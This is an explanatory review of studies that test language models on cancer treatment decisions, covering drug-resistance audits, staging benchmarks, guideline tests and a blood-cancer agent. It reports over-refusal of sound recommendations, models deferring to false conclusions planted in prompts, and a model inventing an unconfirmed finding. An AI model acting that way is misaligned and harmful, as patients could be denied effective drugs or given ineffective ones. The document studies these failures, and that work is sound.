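GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in any of these comparisons, and it was tested on looking up information in CIViC, not on giving advice for patients. Better models will probably invent fewer references and recall more approvals, but the published tests are too small to show by how much. *Expert guided large language models for clinical decision support* (2024), for example, tested a retrieval system built on Google's Gemini Pro with ten fictional patients.

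Two studies from late 2026 examine narrower safety questions. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) gives a model a finished recommendation and has it decide whether the recommendation is supported, unsupported, in need of clinical review or impossible to judge from the information given. It reports over-refusal, which matters because doctors may ignore a model that rejects too many sound recommendations. In their resistance audit, Ashrafi and Daneshjou argue that average accuracy cannot show whether a model is reasoning from evidence or repeating a familiar pairing of gene and drug.

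## Do models recommend drugs that the tumour's mutation resists?

Recommending a cancer's usual drug is most dangerous when the patient's tumour has a mutation that makes it resistant. Cetuximab is a standard drug for colorectal cancer, but tumours with KRAS G12C resist it when patients take it alone. OncoKB also lists these tumours as resistant to tucatinib with trastuzumab. If a model recommended either treatment for the colon cancer patient from the first section, she would probably have the side effects without the benefit and lose months in which another treatment might have worked.

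Ashrafi and Daneshjou measured how often models make this mistake by collecting 58,910 answers from ten models between the end of August and October 2026. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and none belongs to the GPT-6 generation.

### How the audit worked

Each case combines a variant, a cancer type and a drug that the tumour resists according to a knowledge base. The researchers removed entries with vague or conditional wording, such as those on ponatinib and olaparib. This left 1,464 resistance cases: 998 from the Jackson Laboratory's Clinical Knowledgebase (JAX-CKB), 312 from CIViC, 113 from the Cancer Genome Interpreter, 21 from OncoKB and 20 from the Molecular Oncology Almanac. They also collected *controls*, cases where the same sources list the drug as effective against the variant.

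Each question was about a 62-year-old with metastatic cancer. It named the cancer, the variant and a drug the tumour board was considering, and asked whether the drug was "clinically actionable" for that variant. The model had to answer "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" or "do not recommend". Ashrafi and Daneshjou counted the first two answers as endorsing the drug.

Only the CIViC cases (312 resistance cases and 418 controls) were given to all ten models. The remaining answers come from cases in the other knowledge bases, repeated runs and several follow-up experiments.

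### Why the raw rates mislead

The models endorsed between 21.8% and 81.4% of the CIViC drugs that the tumour resists. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, had the highest rate, but it also endorsed 82.3% of the controls. Its rate therefore mainly shows a tendency to endorse drugs whatever the variant.

A low endorsement rate can also be misleading, because the model may still rarely advise against resisted drugs. MedGemma 4B, a small open model tuned for medicine, endorsed 34.6% of the resisted drugs, about the same as GPT-4.1. But it answered "do not recommend" in 1.0% of the resistance cases, compared with 54.2% for GPT-4.1. It usually answered that the evidence was insufficient.

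Subtracting one rate from the other helps, but the resistance cases and the controls differ in other ways. Of the resistance cases, 46% rest only on laboratory evidence (Level D), compared with 28% of the controls, so a model that endorsed whatever had strong evidence would appear to recognise resistance. The groups also contain different genes, so a model could score well just by endorsing well-known drugs for well-known genes.

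Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore compared cases only within the same gene and the same evidence level. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the cases into groups by gene and evidence level, and keep the groups that have at least two resistance cases and two controls.
2. In each group, subtract the share of resistance cases the model endorsed from the share of controls it endorsed.
3. Average these differences, giving each group a weight equal to its number of resistance cases.

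With invented numbers for two groups, the calculation looks like this:

| Group | Resistance cases endorsed | Controls endorsed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR, Level C | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | +45 points |
| ABL1, Level D | 15 of 30 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | +10 points |

Matched difference = (10 × 45 + 30 × 10) / (10 + 30) = 18.75 points

A model that endorsed every control and none of the resisted drugs would score +100, and one that ignored the variant would score about 0. In the real data, 28 groups from 17 genes met the condition and contained 268 of the 312 resistance cases. The researchers calculated the 95% intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of genes, because cases from the same gene tend to resemble each other.

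| Model | Resisted drugs endorsed | Resisted drugs strongly recommended | Controls endorsed | Matched difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7% | 4.5% | 70.1% | +39.7 (+25 to +49) |
| GPT-5 | 21.8% | 11.9% | 68.2% | +38.9 (not reported) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 20.8% | 69.4% | +35.9 (+23 to +56) |
| o4-mini | 21.8% | 13.8% | 61.7% | +29.0 (+21 to +42) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6% | 22.8% | 79.4% | +23.0 (+8 to +33) |
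| GPT-4.1 | 35.3% | 8.0% | 71.1% | +21.8 (+7 to +33) |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 5.8% | 79.9% | +16.7 (+5 to +24) |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.4% | 15.4% | 86.8% | +5.3 (−13 to +20) |
| MedGemma 4B | 34.6% | 26.3% | 58.9% | +4.1 (−8 to +11) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | −2.1 (−15 to +4) |

Matching by gene changed MedGemma's score more than any other model's. MedGemma scored +23.0 when the researchers matched only by evidence level, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from telling genes apart, not variants. For three of the models, the interval includes zero, so the data do not show that they recognise resistance.

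Even the best models score far below +100, partly because they also rejected about 30% of the controls, which lowers the score just as endorsing resisted drugs does. Some of those rejections may be sensible, since 118 of the 418 controls rest on laboratory evidence alone.

### Strong recommendations and confidence

A model that is better at telling resistance from sensitivity can still make more dangerous mistakes. GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4o on the matched difference, but strongly recommended a drug the tumour resisted about twice as often. GPT-4o mostly answered "consider", which a tumour board would probably discuss before acting on. "Consider" can also be reasonable when the evidence of resistance is weak, so Ashrafi and Daneshjou treat the rate of strong recommendations as the main safety figure.

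The models also rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. The three weakest were more confident when they endorsed a resisted drug than when they correctly declined one. The gap was 42 points for GPT-4o mini, 52 for Qwen and 19 for MedGemma. A hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a doctor would therefore miss many of these models' worst mistakes. The stronger models were more confident when they were right, but by 12 points at most.

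A single answer is also less reliable than one would expect from the models' average rates, which hardly changed between runs. When the researchers asked four of the models each question three times, with a setting that lets answers vary, all three answers agreed in only 76% to 89% of the resistance cases.

### How the knowledge base changes the error rate

Three OpenAI models answered the cases from all five knowledge bases. The table shows how many of the resisted drugs they endorsed.

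| Knowledge base | Resistance cases | Share at Level D | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIViC | 312 | 46% | 35.3% | 54.2% | 72.4% |
| JAX-CKB | 998 | 87% | 33.1% | 50.3% | 69.5% |
| Cancer Genome Interpreter | 113 | 21% | 8.8% | 33.6% | 43.4% |
| Molecular Oncology Almanac | 20 | 40% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| OncoKB | 21 | 76% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

GPT-4.1's error rate would have been about 5% in an audit using OncoKB and about 35% in one using CIViC. The error rates of newer models and other vendors' models also depend on the database. Claude Opus 5 endorsed 23.7% of the resisted drugs in CIViC and 6.2% of those in the Cancer Genome Interpreter. The corresponding rates for o4-mini were 21.8% and 1.8%, but its endorsement of controls also halved, from 61.7% to 29.5%, so much of the drop came from declining more drugs of every kind.

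The strength of the evidence explains part of this. In CIViC, Claude Opus 5 endorsed controls more often than resistance cases by 60 points at Level B, 51 at Level C and 21 at Level D. For GPT-4o mini, the gap shrank from 44 points to 10 and then 3. Ashrafi and Daneshjou do not think this shows the models rightly discounting weak evidence of resistance, because the Level D controls are just as weakly supported and most of the models still endorsed them more often. In JAX-CKB, where most cases are at Level D, they could not measure any ability to recognise resistance at the two lowest levels.

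Knowledge bases also differ in content. *A harmonized meta-knowledgebase of clinical interpretations of somatic genomic variants in cancer* (Wagner, Walsh and colleagues, 2020) combined and compared six of them and found that 77% of the variants and 83% of the cited publications appeared in only one. The combined collection later supplied the JAX-CKB, Cancer Genome Interpreter and OncoKB cases for the audit.

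Sometimes the sources contradict each other. Wagner and colleagues looked up an insertion in ERBB2, the gene for HER2, in all six. For lung cancers with this change, JAX-CKB predicted resistance to the drug neratinib on the basis of a phase II trial, while OncoKB listed a response to neratinib for cancer-driving ERBB2 mutations in lung cancer. In 2020, a model that recommended neratinib would have agreed with OncoKB but contradicted JAX-CKB. *Making sense of commercial genomic reports in oncology* describes a pancreatic cancer with extra copies of the KIT gene, for which OncoKB and CIViC did not lead to the same conclusion, so the clinician had to decide.

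To find cases that are less open to dispute, Ashrafi and Daneshjou looked up every CIViC case in OncoKB. OncoKB had an opinion on 175 of the 312 resistance cases and also listed resistance in 41 of them. On those 41, the models separated sharply:

- o4-mini endorsed none of the resisted drugs, and Claude Opus 5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each endorsed one (2.4%).
- GPT-4o endorsed 17, while GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed 19 each.
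- Qwen endorsed 39.

Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly recommended 16 of the 41, or 39%, the highest rate in this group.

One error in 41 is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 13%, and the cases come from only eight genes. It is also unclear why the best models did so much better on these cases. Some of the other CIViC entries may be wrong or too weakly supported to guide treatment, in which case the models were right to endorse the drugs. But variants that two knowledge bases agree on are also likely to be the best known, and so the easiest to recall. The audit can't separate these explanations, and a tumour board needs help mostly with less familiar variants.

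### Stating the resistance and recommending the drug anyway

In a separate conversation, Ashrafi and Daneshjou asked seven of the models directly whether each variant was associated with resistance to the drug. The models answered yes in 63% to 89% of the CIViC resistance cases. The researchers then checked what the same models had recommended.

Claude Opus 5 endorsed 9.9% of the drugs for which it had answered yes when asked about resistance, and 58.9% of those for which it had answered that it did not know, which is roughly what one would hope for. GPT-4o did the opposite, endorsing 60.5% after a yes and 35.4% after a "don't know", as did GPT-4o mini, with 78.3% and 20.7%. GPT-5, tested later, behaved like Claude Opus 5, with 8.0% and 31.0%.

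Most of these endorsements were "consider", but each of the seven models also strongly recommended the drug in some of the cases it had itself called resistant, from 2.6% (Claude Opus 5) to 18.7% (Claude Haiku 4.5).

This does not prove that a model had the knowledge and failed to use it. The researchers asked the resistance question only about resistance cases, so they did not measure how often GPT-4o mini would also have answered yes for a variant that makes the tumour sensitive. A model that tends to agree could say yes to both "is this variant associated with resistance?" and "is this drug actionable?" without weighing the evidence. The models' answers also determined which cases fell under "don't know", and those cases may be harder or easier than the rest.

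Other research has found a similar gap. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with requests that treated one drug as two, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, although earlier tests had shown that they matched such names almost perfectly. When the prompt allowed the models to refuse and told them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 2,005 oncology decisions. In 3% to 9% of the decisions, a model named the correct next step in its reasoning but did not choose it as its answer.

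### Following a false reminder

Ashrafi and Daneshjou next repeated each case in a new prompt, reminded the model that it had concluded the variant confers resistance, and asked for the recommendation again. In a further experiment, they falsely told the model that it had concluded the opposite. For each model, the table covers only the cases it had judged resistant.

| Model | Cases | Endorsed, no reminder | Endorsed, true reminder | Endorsed, false reminder |
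|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 198 | 9.1% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 253 | 23.7% | 0.4% | 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 209 | 42.6% | 2.4% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 239 | 32.6% | 2.1% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 276 | 78.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 228 | 60.5% | 0.9% | 95.2% |

The false reminder shows that the models were largely following whatever conclusion the prompt attributed to them. With it, GPT-4.1's strong recommendations of resisted drugs rose from 6.3% to 55.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 18.7% to 66.5%. Claude Opus 5's barely changed, from 2.6% to 3.9%. The results with the true reminder are therefore not enough to show that asking a model about resistance first, then repeating its answer in the prompt, is a simple remedy.

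The reminder also ended with an instruction to follow the evidence for the specific variant. Giving that instruction without any quoted conclusion lowered endorsement by only 0.9 points on average, so the wording of the instruction does not explain the results.

They did not test whether the models would follow the same false conclusion if it came from someone else. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, made that kind of comparison on general exam questions. After a model had answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option. Seven models gave up their correct answer 48.7% of the time on average when the argument was anonymous, and 55.7% when the prompt said that the model had written it. For GPT-5.1 the rates were 23.4% and 30.4%. The label raised the rate for every model, but the argument alone accounted for most of the reversals. *Beyond Sycophancy*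 (2026) found a much larger effect of the label in moral questions. GPT-4o committed to a position 90% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier judgement, and 29% when it came from a third party. The gap was much smaller in newer models.

Multi-step decision support software often passes the result of one step to the next. If an early step wrongly records that a variant does not cause resistance to a drug, a model that accepts conclusions attributed to another source may recommend that drug, even though it would have answered correctly on its own.

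### What happens when the model gets the evidence

In another experiment, the researchers added the knowledge base's own statement about the case to the prompt. Strong recommendations of resisted drugs fell to between 0.3% and 3.5% in all seven models, from as high as 22.8%. Total endorsement fell to between 6.1% and 23.1%, and most of the remaining endorsements were "consider". Six of the seven models also endorsed more of the controls than before, so they had not just become more cautious. GPT-4o mini gained the most. Its matched difference rose from +5.3 to +74.1, compared with the +59.9 that Claude Opus 5 reached with the same help.

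Each statement came from the same entry that the researchers used to score the answer, so the model was nearly given the answer. The result therefore shows the most that a perfect lookup could achieve. Retrieval systems for tumour boards must first find the right entry, and the spelling-based matching described earlier can confuse neighbouring variants.

In another control resembling that error, the researchers supplied a statement for each resistance case that a different variant of the same gene makes tumours sensitive to a drug. GPT-4o's endorsement of the resisted drug was 54.2% without evidence, 44.6% with this misleading statement and 17.6% with the correct statement. Claude Haiku 4.5's endorsement rose from 44.6% without evidence to 52.6% with the misleading statement. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more cautious whether the added text was right or wrong. A lookup that returns the wrong variant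 would therefore make some models less safe than no lookup.

### Limits of the audit

Ashrafi and Daneshjou preregistered their main test, meaning they published the plan for it before collecting the data. They tested whether, for a given gene and drug, models strongly recommended the drug less often when the variant causes resistance. The test used 14 genes that they had set aside. The result was significant for three of nine models, but none of the three results would stay significant after a strict correction for running nine tests. They describe the overall result as null to weak.

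The researchers devised the matched difference after seeing this result, so they call it exploratory. Choosing a measure after seeing the data can, even unintentionally, favour one that happens to give a clear answer. Some of the checks are reassuring; for example, removing any single gene changed a model's score by at most 9.1 points. But of the six models that scored clearly above zero on the full set of genes, only three (o4-mini, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) also did so on the genes the researchers had set aside. That half of the data is small, so the other three may have fallen short for lack of cases.

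No clinician answered the questions, so the audit can't show whether oncologists would endorse fewer than 21.8% of these drugs. The researchers prepared a sample of 50 cases for clinicians to judge but did not get the answers in time.

The questions also leave out the patient's earlier treatment and general health. A doctor needs both, because a tumour may become resistant to a drug only after the patient has taken it, and a drug with weak evidence may be worth trying once the standard ones have failed. In some cases, the drug is not used for that cancer, so a model can correctly decline it without considering the variant.

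### Rejecting drugs that the evidence supports

A model could avoid recommending drugs that the tumour resists by rejecting every drug, but this would also deny patients drugs that work. *OpenMTB-Audit*, by Ashrafi, Daneshjou and two colleagues, tests for this fault. The researchers wrote 500 fictional lung cancer cases, and a model had to label the recommendation in each as "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "insufficient information". "Partially supported" applies to a drug that suits the variant but needs an oncologist's review, for example because the patient spends most of the day in bed or has already had many treatments.

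GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, were each tested with four sets of instructions and approved at most 2.2% of the 180 unsupported drugs. GPT-4o endorsed more than half of the resisted drugs in the resistance audit, but the unsupported-drug cases are easier. Many pair a drug with the wrong gene or cancer type, and none requires telling apart two variants of the same gene as the resistance cases do. The resistance audit also counted "consider" as an endorsement.

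The researchers define *over-refusal* as the share of the 60 partially supported cases that a model labels as anything else. This rate ranged from 83.3% to 100%. The name is misleading because some of these errors were approvals. With a step-by-step checklist, GPT-4o labelled 29 of the 60 cases "unsupported" and 31 "supported", a label that omits the warning that an oncologist should review the case. These counts are uncertain because the study also reports that 97% of the model's "supported" labels were correct, which could not be true if 31 of them were wrong.

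The 200 sound recommendations show more directly how often models withhold good drugs. The study doesn't list these results for every set-up, but they can be calculated from the overall accuracy and the scores for each type of faulty case.

| Set-up | Safety score (out of 100) | Partially supported cases recognised (of 60) | Sound recommendations labelled "supported" (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain instruction | 76.4 | 1 | 154 |
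| GPT-4o with five CIViC records | 74.1 | 0 | 125 |
| GPT-4o with five CIViC records and steps for verifying evidence | 90.9 | 1 | 74 |
| GPT-4o with a checklist | 90.1 | 0 | 157 (the study's own figure implies 150) |
| Rule-based program | 92.4 | 56 | 168 |

The GPT-4o set-up with the best safety score accepted only 37% of the sound recommendations. The score does not show this because its formula gives no direct credit for accepting a sound recommendation. Points are given for catching faulty recommendations and referring the right cases to a doctor, so a program that rejected everything would get at least 80 points. A hospital that chose its software by this score could end up with a tool that rejects most of its tumour board's correct decisions.

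The rule-based program in the last row, which the same researchers wrote, checks the drug against a table of variants and approvals, looks for missing facts and applies fixed rules, without using a language model. It did far better on the partially supported cases, but it relied on the same evidence collection and definitions that the researchers used to write the cases, so they do not treat its score as clinical validation. When they removed five of the 15 genetic profiles from its table, its accuracy on the affected cases fell to 47.9%, because it answered "insufficient information" for drugs it could no longer check.

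Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the official labels. One agreed with the official label every time and the other in 34 cases. The first recognised all ten partially supported cases and the second recognised eight, so doctors can apply this category, which the models almost never used. The oncologists disagreed most about missing information. The second chose "insufficient information" in only one of the ten cases with that official label, often because the genetic finding seemed enough to judge the drug without knowing the patient's general condition or earlier treatment.

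## If a model reads the facts correctly, is its advice then right?

In the resistance audit, some models stated that a mutation makes a tumour resistant to a drug and still recommended the drug. The same kind of mistake can happen at other steps in cancer care, such as staging. Suppose an MRI report says that a tumour behind the nose has grown into the fat beside the throat but not into the skull. A model might overlook the sentence about the fat, which is a reading error, but it might also quote the sentence and still assign the wrong stage. Better extraction would not prevent the second mistake, which is an error of judgement.

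Most tests score only the final answer, so they cannot separate how well a model reads the facts from how good its advice is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. Their test, NPC-RubricBench, uses the records of 405 patients from two hospitals in Guangzhou, China, all with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose.

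### How NPC-RubricBench grades an answer

The researchers divided each patient's care into six phases: work-up (deciding which tests the patient needs), diagnosis, staging, treatment, toxicity (side effects) and follow-up. They chose one decision point in each suitable phase, 941 in total, and gave the model only the records that existed by then.

Three radiation oncologists wrote templates for the grading criteria. A language model helped fill in each patient's details, and specialists reviewed the results. The 17,688 criteria, about 19 per decision point, fall into five dimensions.

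| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | Whether the answer uses the key facts in the record | Reports a lump on the left of the neck, present for 20 days |
| Status determination | Whether it judges the patient's condition correctly, and whether the evidence is sufficient | Recognises that cirrhosis makes chemotherapy riskier |
| Decision quality | Whether the conclusion or action is right | Names the type of carcinoma that the biopsy showed |
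| Evidence faithfulness | Whether it avoids facts that are not in the record | Does not invent test results |
| Safety adherence | Whether it avoids specified unsafe steps | Does not treat an uncertain finding as definite spread |

On each criterion for evidence, status or decisions, an answer earns 1 point if it meets the criterion, 0.5 if it meets part of it and 0 if it leaves it out. It loses 0.5 if it contradicts the criterion or the evidence. On each faithfulness or safety criterion, it earns 1 or 0. The score is the average multiplied by 100, with negative results raised to zero.

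A staging case has four decision criteria on average, which mostly cover the T, N and M categories and the overall stage. If a model gets N and M right but T wrong, and the overall stage is therefore wrong too, its score is:

100 × (1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 25

Every criterion in a dimension has the same weight, so the score, like F1, does not reflect how serious an error is. Missing the hepatitis test during work-up lowers the score as much as missing the biopsy.

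GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, graded each answer against one criterion at a time. Three doctors then graded 108 answers to 12 cases. They agreed with the model on 80.1% of criteria on average, and with one another on 84.0%. On status determination, both figures were only about 69%. The model agreed with the doctors nearly as often as they agreed with one another, but the researchers hand-picked the 12 cases. About one grade in five is also open to dispute, so differences of a few points between the models being tested mean little.

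### Right evidence, wrong stage

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, had the highest overall decision score of the 30 models (85.6). Its scores in each phase show where evidence and decisions diverge.

| Phase | Evidence grounding | Status determination | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up | 94.3 | 92.1 | 96.7 |
| Diagnosis | 96.3 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| Staging | 90.0 | 73.1 | 54.2 |
| Treatment | 82.6 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
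| Toxicity | 80.5 | 70.2 | 79.3 |
| Follow-up | 71.6 | 66.9 | 82.0 |

In staging, GPT-5.1 found most of the relevant facts but still often reached the wrong conclusion. It made an outright error on 29.4% of the staging decision criteria, fewer than its score of 54.2 suggests, because the half-point penalty pulled the score down further. But none of the 130 patients had distant metastases, so M was probably the easiest category. If GPT-5.1 always got M right, it was wrong on nearly four in ten of the other staging criteria.

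Staging was also a weak point for the other models. All 30 scored lower on staging decisions than their average across the phases, and the best, Gemini 3.1, reached only 56.0. The models sometimes misidentified which structures the tumour had invaded, counted unremarkable lymph nodes as cancerous, or combined the T, N and M categories into the wrong overall stage.

Outdated staging rules may explain part of this. The prompt told the models to use the ninth edition of the staging system, which dates from 2024, but did not include its rules. The models had to recall them, and much of their training text probably described earlier editions. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether supplying the rules would help.

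A small study of five gynaecological cancer cases, *The Gynecology Oncology AI Race*, found what looks like the same problem. Four AI tools, including ChatGPT5 and Claude 4.5, identified a cancer of the womb lining as an aggressive type but assigned it stage IA. That fits the older staging rules, but the 2023 revision puts an aggressive tumour that has grown into the muscle of the womb in stage II.

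Models with similar evidence scores can also give very different advice. During work-up, the small medical model HealthGPT-Pro-4B scored 93.1 for evidence and 37.3 for decisions, while GPT-5.1 scored 94.3 and 96.7. In the treatment phase, the medical model Baichuan-M2-32B scored higher than GPT-5.1 for evidence (90.6 against 82.6) but lower for decisions (69.3 against 94.3). The evidence score depends on the facts an answer mentions, so a model can gain points by listing facts it did not use in its decision, and lose points if a brief answer omits facts it did use.

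### Missing steps and wrong steps

The kind of mistake also varied by phase. The table shows the share of decision criteria that the 30 models left out or got wrong.

| Phase | Left out | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Work-up | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Toxicity | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

These rates pool strong models with many small ones, some of them from 2024, so they overstate how often the best systems make mistakes. GPT-5.1 left out only 1.9% of the work-up decisions and 0.8% of the treatment decisions. The researchers also deliberately added uncommon situations to the test, so the rates do not estimate how often a model would err in an ordinary clinic.

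For work-up, the models usually proposed a biopsy and scans but often omitted hepatitis B screening, organ function tests, or the hearing and dental checks that patients need before treatment. A checklist of required tests would catch these omissions but not a wrong stage, because an incorrectly staged answer still contains a T, an N and an M category. Someone has to compare those categories with the scan, since a staging error can lead to too much or too little treatment.

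### Broad questions and checklists

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the wording of a request matters by asking each question in three ways, with the same records and grading criteria. The standard version named the task, such as determining the patient's clinical stage. The broad version asked only for an assessment of the patient's situation and the next step. The checklist version listed what the answer should contain, such as each category with its evidence, the overall stage and the staging system used.

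All 30 models had lower average decision scores when asked the broad question, by a median of 10.5 points. Work-up was affected most, with lower scores in 88% of comparisons. One answer to the broad question left out the biopsy, the search for distant metastases and the routine blood tests, all of which the same model had included when the question named the task. Some of the drop may come from the grading, since a doctor who asks a broad question might accept a narrower answer than the criteria require.

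Checklists raised the average decision score of 28 models, but the median gain was only 2.2 points. In staging, the score rose in about 18% of comparisons and fell in 20%. Average faithfulness fell in 28 models and average safety in 19. In one case about side effects, the checklist usefully led a model to grade the inflammation of the patient's mouth and throat. But the model also reported an inflamed oesophagus that nobody had confirmed, and advised interrupting radiotherapy without establishing whether it was still under way. Each item on a list prompts a model to enter something, as the spare HER2 slots did in the pathology form that Chow and colleagues tested.

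### Supplying the guideline

Some guidelines let one finding about a tumour override another. *EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. A tumour with a POLE mutation is classed as low-risk even if its cells look aggressive under the microscope. A model can extract "high grade" and "POLE-mutated" correctly and still recommend chemotherapy that the patient doesn't need, because it gives the grade precedence over the mutation.

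Perrone, Parisi and colleagues in Rome tested such judgements, as ASCO AI in Oncology reported in *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making* (2026). Two gynaecological oncologists invented 35 patients who had just had surgery and set the correct answers from the 2025 European guidelines. In March 2026, three models each had to give the stage, the risk group and the next treatment. All three were quick or mid-sized models, not their makers' strongest. Two experts scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. A major safety issue was defined as advice that could plausibly lead to significant overtreatment, undertreatment or otherwise inappropriate care.

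| Model | Stage, risk group and treatment all correct | Answers with a major safety issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65.7% (23 of 35) | 22.9% (8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6% (3) | 54.3% (19) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.9% (1) | 48.6% (17) |

GPT-5.3 gave better treatment advice than you would expect from its 2.9% result. An answer scored 1 out of 2 if it had the right treatment but did not fully match on staging. GPT-5.3's median score was 1, so it recommended the right treatment in at least 18 of the 35 cases. Claude's median was 0, so its treatment advice was wrong in at least 18 cases.

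Six of the cases were designed to lack a fact that the decision depended on. Gemini asked for more information in five of them, and the other two models each did so in three. A confident answer in such a case is an error of judgement even if the model has read everything correctly.

The researchers then gave the models the full guidelines and repeated the 12 cases that none of them had got fully right. Major safety issues in these cases fell from eight to none for Gemini and from ten to four for Claude, but stayed at five for GPT-5.3. For Gemini and Claude, much of the problem seems to have been missing knowledge of the guidelines.

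The size of the improvement is less certain. The retest covered only the 12 cases that Gemini had failed. Some answers would probably have improved on a second attempt without the guidelines, and the retest could not show whether the long document would make correct answers wrong. It also left out 12 of GPT-5.3's 17 safety issues, because they had occurred in cases that Gemini got right.

Models do better when the guideline directly answers the question. *Evaluation of large language models for guideline-based clinical questions* (Borque-Fernando and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from 2024 and 2025 that were given the 2025 European urology guidelines, with the figures and tables rewritten as plain text. Each model answered 25 questions on each of three diseases. Panels of seven to ten experts rated the answers on a nine-point scale over two rounds. The table shows how many answers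 the panels agreed with.

| Disease | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder cancer that has not reached the muscle | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Bladder cancer that has reached the muscle | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Cancer of the upper urinary tract | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 14 of 25 |

These older models scored much higher than the newer ones did in the endometrial test, probably because their task was easier. A question based on a guideline already points to the relevant rule, whereas with a patient's case the model has to work out which rule applies. The scoring may also have been more generous, because the panels rated finished answers, and an expert may accept a reasonable-sounding answer that differs from the one they would have written. Even so, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the guideline, failed to convince the panel on 11 of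 the 25 questions about the upper urinary tract.

### An agent for blood cancers

Treatment for relapsed blood cancers often depends on what the patient has already received and tolerated, and guidelines cover such cases in less detail. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes HemaGuide, a system built for these cases. It runs on a hospital's own computer, and the main tests used the 2025 open model gpt-oss-120b.

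HemaGuide reads the case summary for the tumour board, turns it into structured fields and chooses one of three procedures. For standard cases, it follows guidelines that the team has rewritten as flowcharts. For complicated ones, it searches more than 2,000 earlier cases from the Heidelberg tumour boards for similar patients and consults the literature. If the patient has gene test results, it grades the variants and looks for studies of matching drugs.

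The team measured what each part contributes by adding the parts step by step and testing on 15 cases. Two haematologists scored every recommendation against the tumour board's decision. A recommendation could earn up to four points for the drugs, two for the aim of treatment and four for adapting the dose and risks to the patient. It counted as matching the board if it scored at least eight out of ten.

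- The language model alone matched the board in none of the 15 cases.
- With the flowcharts, it matched in all five standard cases but only one of the five complicated ones.
- The full system matched in 13 of the 15.

The case descriptions were the same throughout, so most of the gain came from guidelines, precedents and other medical knowledge, not from better reading. The zero is partly due to the strict threshold. In another test with a different scale, gpt-oss-120b alone gave a correct recommendation in roughly a quarter to a half of the cases.

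Two larger tests followed. On 555 cases from a hospital in Munich, HemaGuide matched the board in 454 (81.8%). In a one-month trial in Heidelberg, it wrote its recommendation the day before the board met, and the board decided without seeing it. The recommendation matched the board's decision in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%), although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 72% to 90%.

Many of the mismatches were not clear mistakes. In Munich, 57% of them involved a different drug regimen that the researchers considered consistent with guidelines, which leaves about 8% of all Munich cases with some other kind of disagreement. The same calculation for the Heidelberg trial leaves seven of the 64 cases, or 11%. HemaGuide invented a drug or a fact about the patient in only two of the 664 cases in the evaluation, so invention explains very few of the mismatches, and the agent can choose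 the wrong treatment without it.

### What agreement with a tumour board proves

A match with the board means that HemaGuide recommended roughly what a group of specialists chose for that patient. That is strong evidence that the advice is reasonable, particularly in the Heidelberg trial, where neither side could influence the other. It is weaker evidence that the advice is right in every detail, because a recommendation could earn only half the points for the drugs and still reach eight points.

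Whether a model's advice counts as right also depends on which tumour board it is compared with. In *The sarcoma ring trial*, researchers sent the same five patients with soft tissue sarcoma to the tumour boards of 21 specialist centres in German-speaking countries. Median agreement on the treatment was 33.3%, and it rose only to 47.6% when the researchers ignored differences such as whether a therapy came before or after surgery. Yet the boards rated the consensus among their own members at 9.5 out of 10 on average. A model that matched one of these boards perfectly would have disagreed with many of the others.

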